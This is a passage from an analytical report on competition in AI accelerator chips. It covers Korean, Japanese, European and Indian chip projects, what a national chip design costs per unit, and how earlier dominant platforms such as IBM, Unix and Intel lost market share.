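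Rebellions, founded in 2020, designs chips for inference. Its chief executive, Sunghyun Park, told Gordon that the government wanted "one champion". He said it had asked Samsung and SK Hynix to help, and the telecoms companies SK Telecom and KT to become customers. But the government has backed two companies. Its National Growth Fund co-led a $400 million investment in Rebellions in March 2026, then put $280 million into a rival, FuriosaAI, in a round completed by November.

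Rebellions has raised about $850 million, according to *Nvidia is in talks with chip designer Rebellions* (Dina, 2026). Its ATOM chips have been in mass production since 2023 and have customers in Japan, Saudi Arabia and the United States. The company planned to start shipping a much larger chip, the Rebel100, in the second half of 2026 (Wang, 2026, *Rebellions readies Rebel100 shipments as AI inference demand grows*).

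Researchers at Soongsil University in Seoul compared ATOM with Nvidia's A100, a GPU from 2020, in *Performance and Efficiency Gains of NPU-Based Servers over GPUs* (2025). Two ATOM chips generated small images 14% faster than two A100s and drew 94 watts at peak, compared with 314 watts for the A100s. On language models with 8 billion weights, the two A100s were faster and did more work per watt than two ATOM chips. After the researchers installed the serving program vLLM, an eight-chip ATOM server produced 73 tokens a second, 2.9 times as many as the two A100s.

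That last result makes Rebellions look better than it should, because the researchers installed vLLM only on the ATOM server. The A100s produced about 25 tokens a second, although a single A100 can read the model's 16 gigabytes of weights about 97 times a second. The test therefore left most of the GPUs' speed unused. It also served only one request at a time, which few commercial operators do.

#### FuriosaAI

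FuriosaAI's inference chip, RNGD, has been in mass production since January 2026, and Samsung SDS and LG AI Research use it in commercial services, according to Kwon's *퓨리오사AI, 싱가포르 법인 설립…RNGD 아태 공략 본격화* (2026). TSMC makes the chip. FuriosaAI reportedly turned down an $800 million offer from Meta in 2025 (SiliconANGLE, *AI chip developer FuriosaAI reportedly raising up to $500M*, 2026). It has since raised $620 million at a valuation of $2.9 billion.

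FuriosaAI expects to make 20,000 chips in 2026 and more than 40,000 in 2027, according to the announcement carried by Design & Reuse, *FuriosaAI Secures $620 Million Series D*. KoreaTechDesk put output at about 1,000 a month around the middle of 2026. If FuriosaAI had made 6,000 chips by then, it would need to average more than 2,300 a month for the rest of the year to reach 20,000.

Even 20,000 chips a year is a small supply. ServerNews' *Южнокорейский разработчик ИИ-ускорителей FuriosaAI привлёк $620 млн при оценке $2,9 млрд* (2026) lists RNGD's peak 8-bit speed as 512 trillion operations a second, about a quarter of an H100's. A year's output would therefore equal roughly 5,200 H100s, or a fifth of the computing power in the government's order for 13,000 Nvidia GPUs.

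LG chose RNGD after it delivered 2.25 times as much language-model inference per watt as GPUs, according to a company release relayed in Evertiq's *FuriosaAI closes $125M round to scale production of AI inference chip* (2025). Specifications suggest that this advantage doesn't extend to Nvidia's newer chips. A server with eight RNGD cards does about 1.4 quadrillion 8-bit operations a second per kilowatt, while Nvidia's eight-GPU B200 server does about 2.5 quadrillion. FuriosaAI's better argument is that its server draws only about 3 kilowatts, so an older data centre can run it with existing power lines and air cooling.

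#### What the memory industry contributes

Each RNGD carries 48 gigabytes of HBM, so 20,000 of them need 960 terabytes, about as much as 46 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks. A Korean memory maker could supply that without noticeably reducing its deliveries to Nvidia. Being Korean may therefore help FuriosaAI and Rebellions get scarce memory, though it doesn't help FuriosaAI get packaging from TSMC. The two companies probably won't get a lower price for the memory, since SK Hynix and Samsung can sell everything they make to larger customers.

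Nvidia was also in talks with Rebellions in August 2026 about a partnership, an investment or a takeover. LeMagIT's *Puces IA : Nvidia se rapproche de Rebellions, l’étoile montante coréenne* (2026) attributes Rebellions' foreign sales to its freedom from American quotas, and says it would lose this advantage if Nvidia bought it.

On 8 November Nvidia instead announced a partnership with Rebellions, which will connect its next chip, the R200, through Nvidia's NVLink and build it into Nvidia's rack design. SK Telecom plans to install the systems with support from South Korea's science ministry. Rebellions avoids developing its own rack-scale network, which has been one of AMD's hardest problems, but South Korea's leading "sovereign" chip will depend on Nvidia for the links between processors. *Rebellions' IPO plan tests market appetite for inference chips* (Wang, 2026) reports that the company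 is also preparing to list its shares in South Korea in the first half of 2027. A place on Nvidia's platform may make those shares easier to sell to investors.

### Japan

Preferred Networks, a Tokyo AI company, built its MN-Core chips largely for its own research. Reuther and colleagues say the second generation is aimed at training and supports 64-bit numbers, and they expect later versions to split into separate chips for training and inference. TSMC made the first generation, and in 2024 Preferred Networks chose Samsung to make a later one. Preferred Networks' investors include Toyota, which put in about ¥10.5 billion in 2017.

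A supercomputer built from the first MN-Core led the Green500 list of energy-efficient supercomputers three times in 2020 and 2021. The list ranks machines by how efficiently they solve equations in 64-bit arithmetic, so the result is weak evidence of how well the chip would run a language model.

Fujitsu is developing MONAKA, a general-purpose processor that TSMC will manufacture, for release in 2027. In 2025, the state research institute RIKEN decided to combine a later Fujitsu processor with Nvidia GPUs in the successor to Japan's Fugaku supercomputer, due around 2030. Fugaku runs entirely on Fujitsu processors, without GPUs, so its successor will depend more on Nvidia.

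Japan has put far more public money into manufacturing than into accelerator design. Rapidus, a foundry set up in 2022, is using IBM technology to develop a 2-nanometre process. It made its first working test transistors in July 2025 and plans mass production in 2027. The government's plans in late 2025 would bring its total support for Rapidus to about ¥2.9 trillion (nearly $19 billion), less than half of what TSMC spent on plant and equipment in 2025 alone. Rapidus will need foreign customers to fill its factory, because Japanese accelerator designers order far too few chips.

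### Europe

Europe's best-known chip project, Rhea1, is a general-purpose processor rather than an accelerator. It was designed by SiPearl, a French company that grew out of an EU research programme, and is made by TSMC. The chip is years behind its original schedule. SiPearl completed a €130 million funding round in 2025. Its first large order is for the JUPITER supercomputer, where Rhea1 will run the part of the machine that doesn't use GPUs.

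The Dutch company Axelera makes accelerators, mainly for cameras, robots and factory inspection. Its first product, Metis, is on sale, and the EU has promised up to €61.6 million towards a data-centre chip called Titania. Private investors added more than $250 million in early 2026.

In *NPU Hardware Evaluation v1.0*, Baltieri and Peruzzi (2026) tried to run 12 image-recognition models on Metis, and six failed because the chip or its software didn't support them. Nvidia's RTX A5000, a workstation card from 2021, ran all 12. On ResNet-50, a standard model, a single Metis chip processed 516 images a second and the A5000 processed 2,844. But Metis is rated at no more than 15 watts and the A5000 at 230, so by those ratings Metis processed nearly three times as many images per watt. Metis may be an excellent choice for a factory that uses one supported model, but a customer who changes models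 often could find that the chip can't run the next one.

Axelera's newer chip, Europa, has about three times the peak speed of Metis. Baltieri and Peruzzi had no Europa hardware to test, but its specifications suggest that a language model with 8 billion one-byte weights could give a single user at most about 25 tokens a second without special techniques, because the chip reads memory at 200 gigabytes a second. That is fast enough for a small assistant on a local machine, but an H100 reads memory almost 17 times as fast.

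Titania is part of DARE, an EU-backed programme with a first-phase budget of about €240 million. DARE is developing three kinds of chip with different companies, so the budget averages about €80 million per kind. Rebellions has raised roughly ten times that average.

#### Graphcore

Graphcore, founded in Bristol in 2016, raised about $700 million from private investors, much more than most European chip companies. Investors valued it at $2.8 billion at the end of 2020. TSMC made its chips, which competed with GPUs in training and inference. In the MLPerf tests of late 2021, 16 Graphcore chips trained ResNet-50 in about 28 minutes, slightly faster than a server with eight Nvidia A100s.

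Graphcore's business still failed. In 2022 it had revenue of $2.7 million and lost about $205 million before tax. SoftBank bought it in 2024, reportedly for about $600 million, which was less than investors had put in.

Graphcore struggled partly because it had bet on very fast memory on the processor instead of HBM. Each chip had about 900 megabytes of this memory, which suited the image models of the time, but a language model the size of GPT-3, with 350 gigabytes of weights, would fill the fast memory of almost 400 chips. Graphcore could attach ordinary memory, but it was much slower. Customers would also have had to learn a new programming platform from a company that might not survive.

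The British government didn't become a major customer either. In 2023 Graphcore's chief executive, Nigel Toon, asked the government to reserve part of its new computing budget for British chips. The government spent £225 million on Isambard-AI, a supercomputer with 5,448 Nvidia chips. A single public order can't sustain an accelerator company that has few other buyers. Even if Graphcore had received the whole £225 million and its chips had cost nothing to make, the money would have covered only about 17 months of losses at the 2022 rate.

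### India

India has many chip engineers, but most work for foreign companies, including Nvidia. Its own accelerator projects are at an early stage. Krutrim, an AI company founded by the head of the taxi firm Ola, said in 2024 that it would launch its Bodhi 1 chip in 2026. In early 2025 the technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said India could have its own GPU within three to five years. Neither project had an independently tested product by the end of 2025.

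The Indian government has committed about $10 billion to its wider semiconductor programme. The largest factory it supports, which Tata is building with the Taiwanese foundry PSMC, will use 28-nanometre and older processes, so India would need TSMC or Samsung to manufacture a competitive data-centre accelerator.

For now India mainly subsidises access to foreign chips. Its IndiaAI Mission, which has a budget of about $1.2 billion over five years, had gathered more than 38,000 accelerators by late 2025. It offered them to researchers and start-ups for less than a dollar an hour. Most are Nvidia GPUs, but the programme also accepted accelerators from AMD, Intel, Amazon and Google.

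### How many chips a national design needs

If a company spends $500 million on a new accelerator and its software every two years, its design cost per chip depends on how many chips it sells before the next generation arrives. The $500 million figure is a modest assumption, since the three largest recent funding rounds at Rebellions and FuriosaAI total more than twice as much.

| Chips sold in two years | Design cost per chip |
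|---|---|
| 20,000, bought by one government | $25,000 |
| 60,000, FuriosaAI's plan for 2026 and 2027 | $8,300 |
| 500,000, bought by a group of countries | $1,000 |
| 10 million, assumed for Nvidia | $50 |

If a government spent $500 million designing a chip and bought 20,000 of them, the design would cost $25,000 per chip before any silicon was paid for. Nvidia would recover the same amount by charging $50 per chip. The actual gap is smaller, because Nvidia spends far more than $500 million on each generation. Its operating expenses are about 8% of revenue, or roughly $3,000 on a $37,000 GPU, but its customers get better software and a new system every year for that money.

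If the national chip costs $8,000 to make and replaces $15,000 worth of Nvidia hardware, each one saves $7,000, and the company breaks even at about 71,000 chips per generation. FuriosaAI's plan would come fairly close to that number. With only 20,000 chips, the savings are $140 million, and the government has to cover the other $360 million, or $180 million a year.

### Subsidise, pool or diversify

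Security is the main argument for paying that $180 million. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that would have capped exports of advanced chips to most countries, including India, Poland and Switzerland. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May, but the episode showed how quickly access could change. Akimitsu adds that a national competition authority can't break up a bottleneck in another country, which leaves industrial policy as one of the few ways to reduce it.

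If a government expected a 2% chance each year of losing access to foreign chips, domestic chips would have to prevent at least $9 billion of damage for the subsidy to pay for itself. However, chips made by TSMC would not protect against a crisis in Taiwan, and 20,000 small accelerators would replace only a fraction of what a large economy uses. Storing spare GPUs might provide more security, at least for the few years before they became obsolete.

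A domestic chip can also improve a country's bargaining position with Nvidia. Nvidia's agreement with Rebellions is some evidence of this, since it gave a small competitor access to technology that Nvidia once kept for its own products. But Amazon obtained similar access, and Nvidia also benefits when rivals build on its platform. If Nvidia makes a concession during a shortage, it is more likely to deliver chips earlier than to lower the price, as with hyperscalers that have custom chips.

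The third argument for subsidy is that a national company can succeed in a niche. Inference in older data centres, factory cameras and government offices does not require the fastest chip or clusters of 10,000 chips. FuriosaAI and Axelera already have customers in these markets. Governments can help by promising to buy a certain number of chips if they pass an open test, which costs nothing if the chips fail.

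Pooling demand does the most to lower the design cost per chip. The EU already buys supercomputers jointly, and its planned "AI gigafactories" would hold around 100,000 accelerators each, so five of them could spread the design cost over 500,000 chips. Pooling is difficult politically as well as technically. Each government wants work for its own companies, as DARE's division among several chips suggests, and gigafactory operators would have to accept a new chip in place of Nvidia's.

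Buying from several foreign vendors is cheaper than developing a domestic accelerator and can start at once. India's programme gives users some choice of platform and makes it easier to move work if one supplier raises its prices. Because the suppliers are all American, the programme offers little protection against US export restrictions. Adding Korean accelerators would help and give Rebellions and FuriosaAI the foreign orders they need.

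South Korea has the strongest case for continued subsidy, because its companies have working chips, local memory suppliers and paying customers. Europe has a reasonable case for subsidising inference chips if its governments concentrate their money on fewer designs. India would probably gain more in the next few years from buying a mix of accelerators and using software that runs on several platforms than from developing its own data-centre accelerator.

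## How earlier dominant computing platforms lost ground

IBM, Sun Microsystems and Intel each led a part of computing and later lost at least some of its market to rivals. But IBM still dominates mainframes, and Microsoft's Windows still runs most personal computers. Nvidia's rivals are trying several approaches that earlier challengers used, so the older cases give some idea of which ones work and how long they take.

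### How a small lead can decide a market

The economist W. Brian Arthur set out the basic theory of lock-in in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). In his model, two technologies, A and B, compete for buyers who arrive in random order. Half the buyers, called R, naturally prefer A, and the other half, called S, prefer B. Each technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it, because experience with it leads to better versions. Buyers pick whichever technology is worth more to them when they arrive, and they keep it.

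In this example, n_A and n_B are the numbers of earlier buyers of each technology, and each of them adds 0.1 to its value.

| Buyer | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| R | 10 + 0.1n_A | 7 + 0.1n_B |
| S | 6 + 0.1n_A | 8 + 0.1n_B |

At first each type buys its favourite, and A's lead rises and falls like the score in a coin-tossing game. But S buyers prefer B by only 2 points, so once A is more than 20 users ahead (2 / 0.1), they choose A too. From then on everyone buys A. B wins in the same way if it gets more than 30 users ahead.

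One technology will eventually take the whole market, but nobody can know in advance which one. If A wins once it leads by U purchases and B wins once it leads by L, A's chance of winning is L / (U + L). Here U is 21 and L is 31, so A has about a 60% chance, and the contest lasts about 650 purchases on average.

Small subsidies can't undo lock-in. Once A leads by 500 users, an S buyer gets 48 points more from A than from B, so a subsidy of 5 points for B changes nothing. A subsidy of 60 points would bring every new buyer to B, and if it lasted long enough, B would drive out A. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) adds that buyers' expectations can strengthen lock-in, since people avoid a technology they expect others to avoid.

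Arthur's model leaves out several things that matter for AI chips. In the model, nobody owns the two technologies or sets their prices, each buyer is tiny, and the gains from adoption never level off. Arthur points out that if the gains do level off, the two technologies can share the market.

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) made a similar argument from the history of the typewriter. Typists learned QWERTY because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists knew the layout. Retraining was costly, so the layout survived after the mechanical reasons for it had gone.

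In a 1985 paper on network effects, Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro analysed when companies will make their products compatible. Suppose one network has 80 users and another has 20. If the two become compatible, the small company's customers gain access to 80 more users, while the large company's customers gain access to only 20. The large company therefore usually has less to gain and may resist.

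### Does lock-in preserve bad standards?

Arthur called QWERTY "manifestly inefficient" and mentioned reports that a rival layout, Dvorak, was 35% faster. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Liebowitz and Margolis found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior, and the ergonomic studies they cited put Dvorak's advantage at only about 2% to 6%.

The size of the gain matters because an employer could retrain its own typists without waiting for anyone else. Suppose a typist costs $50,000 a year and retraining takes four weeks, or about $3,800. If retraining made the typist 35% more productive, the employer would recover the cost in less than three months. With a 4% gain, it would take almost two years, and the typist might leave before then. Few employers retrained their staff, which is some evidence that the gain was small.

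Liebowitz and Margolis argue that inferior standards seldom survive when the gain from switching is large, because somebody can profit by organising the change. A supplier can sell cheaply at first, lend equipment or pay for retraining. AMD's warrants for OpenAI and Meta are a similar payment. The argument is weaker when the benefit depends on thousands of users moving together, because no single company can collect enough of the gain to pay for the move.

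David replied in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’* that critics had misunderstood what path dependence implied for policy. Early events can decide which standard wins even if the winner is no worse than the loser. A company that challenges a leader with a slightly better product will probably fail, but one with a much better or cheaper product may succeed if someone pays for the transition.

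### Growing up in another market

The economists Bresnahan and Greenstein define a platform in *Mobile Computing* as a set of compatible components on which companies and users build applications. In *Technological Competition and the Structure of the Computer Industry* (1999), they studied 30 years of competition between computer platforms. They found that new platforms usually started with new groups of users and entered the leader's market later, a pattern they called indirect entry.

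Competing directly for IBM's business customers was difficult because their programs and staff were tied to IBM. Scientists, factory engineers and hobbyists had no such ties, so a newcomer could sell to them, attract programmers and improve its machines with little interference from IBM. By the time it approached IBM's customers, it already had its own network of users and programmers. *How open is open enough* (2003) summarises this strategy as avoiding competition with established platforms until the new one reaches critical mass.

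Clayton Christensen gave a related explanation in *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997), using disk drive makers as his example. The leading companies of the 1970s sold 14-inch drives to mainframe manufacturers, who wanted more capacity. New companies sold 8-inch drives, which held less but fitted into minicomputers. The leaders saw little reason to make a product their best customers didn't want. The smaller drives then improved quickly enough to serve mainframes too, and most of the old leaders went out of business. Christensen called this disruption.

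The historian Jill Lepore argued in 2014 that Christensen had chosen cases and end dates that suited his theory. Seagate, for example, was late with a smaller drive but remained one of the industry's largest companies. In 2015 Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh asked experts about 77 of Christensen's examples and found that only seven met all four of the theory's main conditions. Disruption does happen, but the theory is a poor general predictor of what will happen to a leading company.

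*Schumpeterian Competition and Diseconomies of Scope* (Bresnahan, Greenstein and Henderson, 2012) offers a third explanation, which applies even if the leader's managers aren't complacent. A company's old and new businesses have to share some assets, such as its reputation. If customers of the two businesses want different things, the shared reputation suits neither, and the managers of each business fight over it. A newcomer avoids this conflict because it has no old business to protect.

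### IBM mainframes

IBM introduced its System/360 in 1964, a family of large and small computers that could all run the same programs. A growing company could buy a bigger machine without rewriting its software. The managers of IBM's existing computer lines all opposed the project, according to Bresnahan and colleagues, but it became the most profitable product introduction in the history of computing. In 1965 IBM had about 65% of the American computer market.

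Other companies soon made compatible machines. Gene Amdahl, one of the System/360's designers, left IBM and shipped his first in 1975. Customers could run their IBM programs on it unchanged, often paying less for the same speed. IBM responded in 1977 with a faster machine and price cuts.

Copies of IBM's mainframes took sales from the company for 25 years, but IBM kept control of the standard. In 2000 IBM moved its mainframes from 32-bit to 64-bit addresses, which let programs use far more memory. Amdahl's company, by then owned by Fujitsu, estimated that a compatible design would cost $1 billion and left the business. Hitachi stopped competing too.

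IBM lost more ground to computers that did other jobs. Digital Equipment Corporation sold minicomputers to laboratories and factories from the 1960s, and later to offices. IBM's share of the whole computer market fell from about 60% in 1970 to 32% in 1980. Its revenue still rose from $7.5 billion to $26.2 billion over the decade, because the market grew much faster than IBM's share fell.

IBM's revenue fell only after personal computers and networks of small servers began to take over work from mainframes. It peaked at $69 billion in 1990 and was about $63 billion in 1993, when IBM lost $8.1 billion. Louis Gerstner, who became chief executive that year, later wrote that annual mainframe revenue had dropped from $13 billion to less than $7 billion in three years. Over the next seven years, Gerstner used cheaper chip technology to cut the price of a unit of mainframe computing power by 96%,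 and kept many customers who might otherwise have left.

IBM has survived in the mainframe market and has almost no direct competition there today. Banks and airlines still run programs that descend from the System/360. When IBM launched a new mainframe in 2025, its mainframe revenue rose 70% in one quarter.

#### What antitrust cases did to IBM

A 1956 settlement with the US government required IBM to sell its machines as well as lease them, and to license its patents. Buyers could then resell IBM computers or have other companies maintain them. The government sued again in 1969 for monopolisation, but dropped the case in 1982 without winning a court order against IBM.

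The second case may still have affected IBM's behaviour. In June 1969 IBM announced that it would charge separately for software and services it had previously included with the hardware. This let independent software companies compete with products that had appeared to be free. IBM also had commercial reasons for the change, so historians disagree about how much the lawsuit influenced it.

In Europe, IBM promised in 1984 that soon after announcing a new machine, it would disclose the technical details that compatible manufacturers needed. This helped existing rivals keep up, but it didn't stop them from leaving the market when the next generation became too expensive.

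### The IBM PC and its clones

IBM entered the personal computer market in August 1981. To save time, it bought the processor from Intel and the operating system from Microsoft, and both suppliers could sell to other companies. IBM's main protection was its copyright on the BIOS, a small program that connects the operating system to the hardware.

Compaq found a legal way around IBM's copyright on the BIOS. One team studied what the BIOS did and wrote a description, and a second team, which had never seen IBM's code, wrote a new program from that description. Compaq shipped its compatible computer in 1983. A year later Phoenix Technologies began selling a similar BIOS to anyone, so a new manufacturer could buy every part it needed.

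IBM had about a quarter of American personal computer sales in 1983 and about 8% of world sales by the mid-1990s. It had lost control of the PC standard well before then. In 1986 Compaq shipped a computer with Intel's new 386 processor before IBM did. IBM introduced a new internal design in 1987 and charged other manufacturers to use it, but nine of them agreed on an alternative the next year. Customers stayed with the machines that ran their existing software and accepted their existing expansion cards.

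Bresnahan and colleagues reject the view that IBM's managers didn't understand the PC. IBM's $4 billion PC business would have been the world's third-largest computer company on its own. Its success depended on quick releases and open designs, while mainframe customers valued reliability and close support. As more mainframe customers bought PCs, they began to see faults in the PCs as signs of problems across IBM. The company eventually resolved the conflict between the two businesses in favour of mainframes, which left the PC business less able to compete with independent companies.

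Revenue at IBM's PC division grew from about $4 billion in the mid-1980s to more than $9 billion in 2003, even as its market share fell. But the division was losing money by then, and IBM sold it to Lenovo in 2005. Microsoft and Intel earned most of the industry's profits, because nearly every manufacturer needed their products and could not easily replace them.

#### Why Windows survived

Microsoft's Windows is the best example of a platform that kept its market. In 1999 a federal judge found that Microsoft supplied more than 95% of operating systems for Intel-compatible PCs. By 2025 Windows still had around 70% of desktop web use, with most of the rest on Apple's computers, Linux and Google's ChromeOS.

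The US government sued Microsoft in 1998 for illegally protecting its Windows monopoly. A court ordered the company's break-up in 2000, but an appeals court reversed the order. Microsoft then agreed to a settlement that stopped it from punishing PC makers that promoted rival software and required it to disclose some technical information. The settlement had little effect on Windows' share of PCs, though it may have made it harder for Microsoft to restrict new internet companies.

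Phones and internet services made Windows less important without replacing it on PCs. Bresnahan and colleagues argue that Microsoft's need to protect Windows kept it from building an open internet business, much as protecting its mainframes had constrained IBM's PC business. Microsoft's revenue still rose from $23 billion in fiscal 2000 to $62.5 billion in fiscal 2010.

### Unix and Linux

In the 1990s, companies that needed powerful servers often bought Unix systems from Sun, Hewlett-Packard or IBM. Each supplier had its own version of Unix and its own processor. A program written for one supplier's system usually had to be changed to run on another's, and a customer who wanted Sun's software also had to buy Sun's hardware.

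Linux made it easier to move Unix programs from one manufacturer's servers to another's. Linus Torvalds began the free operating system in 1991, and its programmers reproduced most of the standard functions that Unix programs call. A company with a program written in C, a common programming language, could often recompile it for Linux, fix any incompatibilities and run it on an ordinary server with an Intel or AMD processor. It could then buy its next server from whichever manufacturer was cheapest.

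The web also helped, because internet companies needed thousands of cheap servers and many had no old Unix programs to move. Google built its data centres from inexpensive PC parts running Linux. This work made Linux more reliable, and larger companies began to trust it for databases and other important jobs. IBM, which sold Unix systems itself, said it would spend $1 billion on Linux in 2001.

Even so, proprietary Unix declined slowly. It had about a third of worldwide server revenue in 2005, according to the research firm IDC, and still had about 14% at the end of 2013, more than 20 years after the first version of Linux. Linux had nearly 29% by then.

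As Sun lost market share, its revenue fell from more than $18 billion in its 2001 fiscal year to about $11 billion in 2009. The collapse of internet start-ups after 2000 accounts for much of the early drop, because they had been eager customers. Oracle bought Sun in January 2010. IBM was less exposed because it also sold mainframes, services and Linux servers.

### Intel's server processors

The low-cost servers that replaced Unix systems made Intel the leader in server processors. AMD could compete with it directly because IBM had wanted a second source for its PC's processor, so Intel licensed its design to AMD in 1982. Later disputes and settlements left AMD with the right to make processors that run the same programs as Intel's. Both companies' compatible processors are known as x86.

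AMD's first attempt in servers shows that a challenger can win a large share of a market and still lose it. AMD introduced the Opteron processor in 2003 and had about a quarter of x86 server shipments by 2006. Intel then released better chips, AMD's next designs disappointed, and AMD's share fell below 1% by 2017. During the same period, Intel paid computer makers rebates that AMD said were meant to exclude it, and in 2009 Intel paid AMD $1.25 billion to settle their disputes.

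AMD tried again in 2017 with its EPYC processors. This time Intel had serious manufacturing problems. Its 10-nanometre process was years late, and the first mainstream Intel server processor to use it arrived in 2021. AMD owned no factories by then and bought its chips from TSMC, whose technology had moved ahead of Intel's.

| Quarter | AMD's share of x86 server processors | Intel's share |
|---|---|---|
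| Q4 2017 | About 1% | About 99% |
| Q4 2024 | 25.7% | 74.3% |
| Q4 2025 | 28.8% | 71.2% |
| Q1 2026 | 33.2% | 66.8% |
| Q2 2026 | 34.5% | 65.5% |
| Q3 2026 | 35.5% | 64.5% |

These figures come from Mercury Research and count processors. heise online's *Processors* reports the two fourth-quarter figures for 2024 and 2025, and TweakTown's *AMD hits an all-time high x86 CPU market share record* covers the first quarter of 2026. The next two figures come from *Intel’s CPU Market Share Falls To 31-Year Low* (Martin, 2026) and *AMD Snatches More Server CPU Share As Intel Rallies In Desktop Market* (Lilly, 2026).

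AMD's share is considerably higher by revenue, at 46.2% in the first quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD reaches 46% of server x86 CPU revenue*. This implies that its average server processor sold for about 1.7 times as much as Intel's. Martin reports that AMD's unit share in the second quarter would have been 46.4% if Mercury had included the chips AMD sells for networking and storage equipment in data centres, as Intel does with its own.

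#### Amazon's Arm chips

Cloud companies also began to make their own server processors. Amazon introduced Graviton in 2018, using a design licensed from Arm. Amazon says Graviton has made up more than half of the processor capacity it has added since about 2023. Linux made the switch to Arm much easier, because most cloud programs already ran on Linux and programmers could recompile them. Customers who use Amazon's managed databases may not notice which processor their databases run on.

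Published figures for Arm's share differ greatly because they measure different things. WhatPSU's *AMD Achieves Record Server CPU Market Share in Q1 2026* puts Arm chips at 17.7% of all server processors shipped that quarter. If x86 chips made up the rest, Intel's share of the whole market was about 55%, compared with the 66.8% in the table. Wang (2026) reports in *Arm says it tops 50% share in hyperscale cloud* that Arm claims more than half of the hyperscale cloud market.

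In *Arm servers capture over 45% of data center market revenue* (2026), Shilov attributes Arm's share of server revenue largely to GPU systems. Nvidia's racks contain its own Arm processors, and the revenue figure counts the full price of each machine, even though most of that price is for the GPUs. The 17.7% figure is a much better guide to Arm's success as a server processor.

#### Intel's share fell, but did its sales?

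Intel's data-centre revenue fell from about $23 billion in 2021 to $15.5 billion in 2023. It lost customers to AMD and Arm, and cloud companies were moving spending towards GPUs. Demand for ordinary processors has since risen sharply because AI agents need them too. Intel's data-centre revenue rose 59% in the second quarter of 2026, although its share of units reached a new low.

The pattern continued in the third quarter. Tom's Hardware's *Intel reclaims overall CPU market share for the first time since 2025* reports that server processor shipments grew 20% over the year. Because of that growth, Intel shipped about 7% more server processors than a year earlier, even though its share fell from 72.2% to 64.5%. AMD shipped about 53% more.

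### Testing the old routes on AI accelerators

| Leader | What weakened it | Time taken | Change in share | Leader's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM in computers | Minicomputers, then PCs and small servers | About 25 years | 60% in 1970 to 32% in 1980 | Rose until 1990, then fell |
| IBM in PCs | Legal copies built from standard parts | About six years to lose the standard | A quarter of US sales in 1983 to 8% of world sales by the mid-1990s | Rose, with losses later |
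| Unix suppliers | Linux on standard processors | More than 20 years | A third of server revenue in 2005 to 14% in 2013 | Sun's fell by more than a third |
| Intel in servers | Compatible AMD chips and Amazon's own processors | Nine years so far | 99% of x86 units in 2017 to 64.5% in 2026 | Fell, then recovered |

#### Compatible copies

AMD's server processors are a useful benchmark for how fast a compatible rival can grow. They ran existing x86 programs without porting, and Intel made serious manufacturing mistakes, yet AMD gained less than 4 percentage points of market share a year on average. If Nvidia's share of new sales fell from two-thirds at that rate, it would still be above 40% six years later.

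AMD has a harder task in accelerators, because its GPUs can't directly run programs compiled for CUDA, and Nvidia has made no comparable mistake. Nvidia's licence clause against translating compiled code fits Katz and Shapiro's theory that the owner of the larger network gains least from compatibility. In 2021 the US Supreme Court ruled that Google's copying of part of Java's programming interface was fair use. The ruling gives some legal encouragement to companies that imitate CUDA's functions, though the court decided only that case.

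Amdahl's history also suggests that copies are vulnerable when the leader can change the standard, as Nvidia can with CUDA. IBM lost control of the PC because it owned too few of the machine's parts, whereas Nvidia owns the processor design, the low-level software and the links between chips.

#### Software that makes hardware interchangeable

PyTorch and similar frameworks resemble the standard functions that let Unix programs move to Linux. But a recompiled Unix program usually ran fast enough, while AI kernels need tuning for each chip.

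This route took more than two decades against Unix, but it could be faster for AI accelerators now that coding agents do much of the porting. Old business programs with missing documentation slowed the move away from Unix, but AI developers replace their models so often that they regularly get a chance to write for another chip.

#### A new use

Nvidia itself became a leader indirectly, by moving from games and research into data centres, where it took spending that might have gone to Intel. Its Arm processors now compete with Intel's inside AI racks. *Arm-based servers take the lead in 4Q26 growth* (Lee and Li, 2026) points to Arm machines as the fastest-growing servers in the last quarter of 2026.

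Nvidia already sells heavily to customers for inference, which seems the obvious new use for a challenger to target. IBM, by contrast, left many scientists and engineers poorly served when minicomputers appeared. Small models on phones and laptops fit that earlier pattern better, because Apple and other companies can improve chips there without selling to data centres. Those chips would threaten Nvidia's main business only if they became far more powerful or the work moved out of data centres.

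Christensen's account of disruption fits the top of the AI chip market poorly. It requires leading products to become better than most customers need, so that a simpler one is good enough, but AI laboratories still say that a lack of computing power limits their growth. Simpler chips may be good enough sooner for some inference customers, since a small company that uses AI to answer routine questions gains little from the fastest rack.

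Google's TPUs are the best example of indirect entry. Google used them for more than ten years before it delivered any to customers' own data centres, and by then it had built the software and paid for several generations of chips. China may give Huawei a similar protected market in which to improve.

#### Large buyers that make their own

Amazon's Graviton, an Arm server processor, is the closest precedent for custom accelerators, and it suggests that their growth could be fast but limited. Graviton took about five years to reach half of Amazon's new processor capacity. But Arm chips from all companies still make up less than a fifth of server processors, because thousands of other buyers have no chip of their own.

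The limit is higher in AI, since the five hyperscalers own most of the world's capacity. Large buyers also weaken Arthur's lock-in. In the earlier example, suppose that users beyond the first 50 add nothing, because by then the software is good enough. A has 40 users and B has none, and an S buyer counts each machine it needs as another user. If it needs 10 machines, A is worth 11 points per machine and B only 9, so it chooses A. If it needs 100, each technology gets the full benefit of 50 users. A is still worth 11, but B is worth 13, so the buyer chooses B.

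A hyperscaler can therefore create enough users for its chip on its own, while small buyers still choose what most others use. That would divide the market, with custom chips inside the largest companies and Nvidia's GPUs nearly everywhere else. Google's outside sales of TPUs will test whether the division lasts.

Nvidia could also face the kind of internal conflict that hurt IBM. It now lets some rivals connect their chips through NVLink, and it sells Groq-based chips for fast inference. If those businesses took sales from its GPUs, its GPU managers would have reason to restrict them. Any conflict is small so far because both businesses mostly add to sales of Nvidia's racks.

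#### Antitrust remedies

None of the four leaders lost its position mainly because of a court order. The cases took years, and the most useful remedies opened interfaces or let customers buy separately products that had been sold only together. These remedies helped newcomers who had a good product and a new group of users. A similar remedy for Nvidia might stop it from tying networking equipment to GPUs or restricting translation of CUDA programs. The US government has not yet sued, and a case that lasted as long as IBM's would end around 2040, many chip generations from now.

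#### Faster replacement and shared factories

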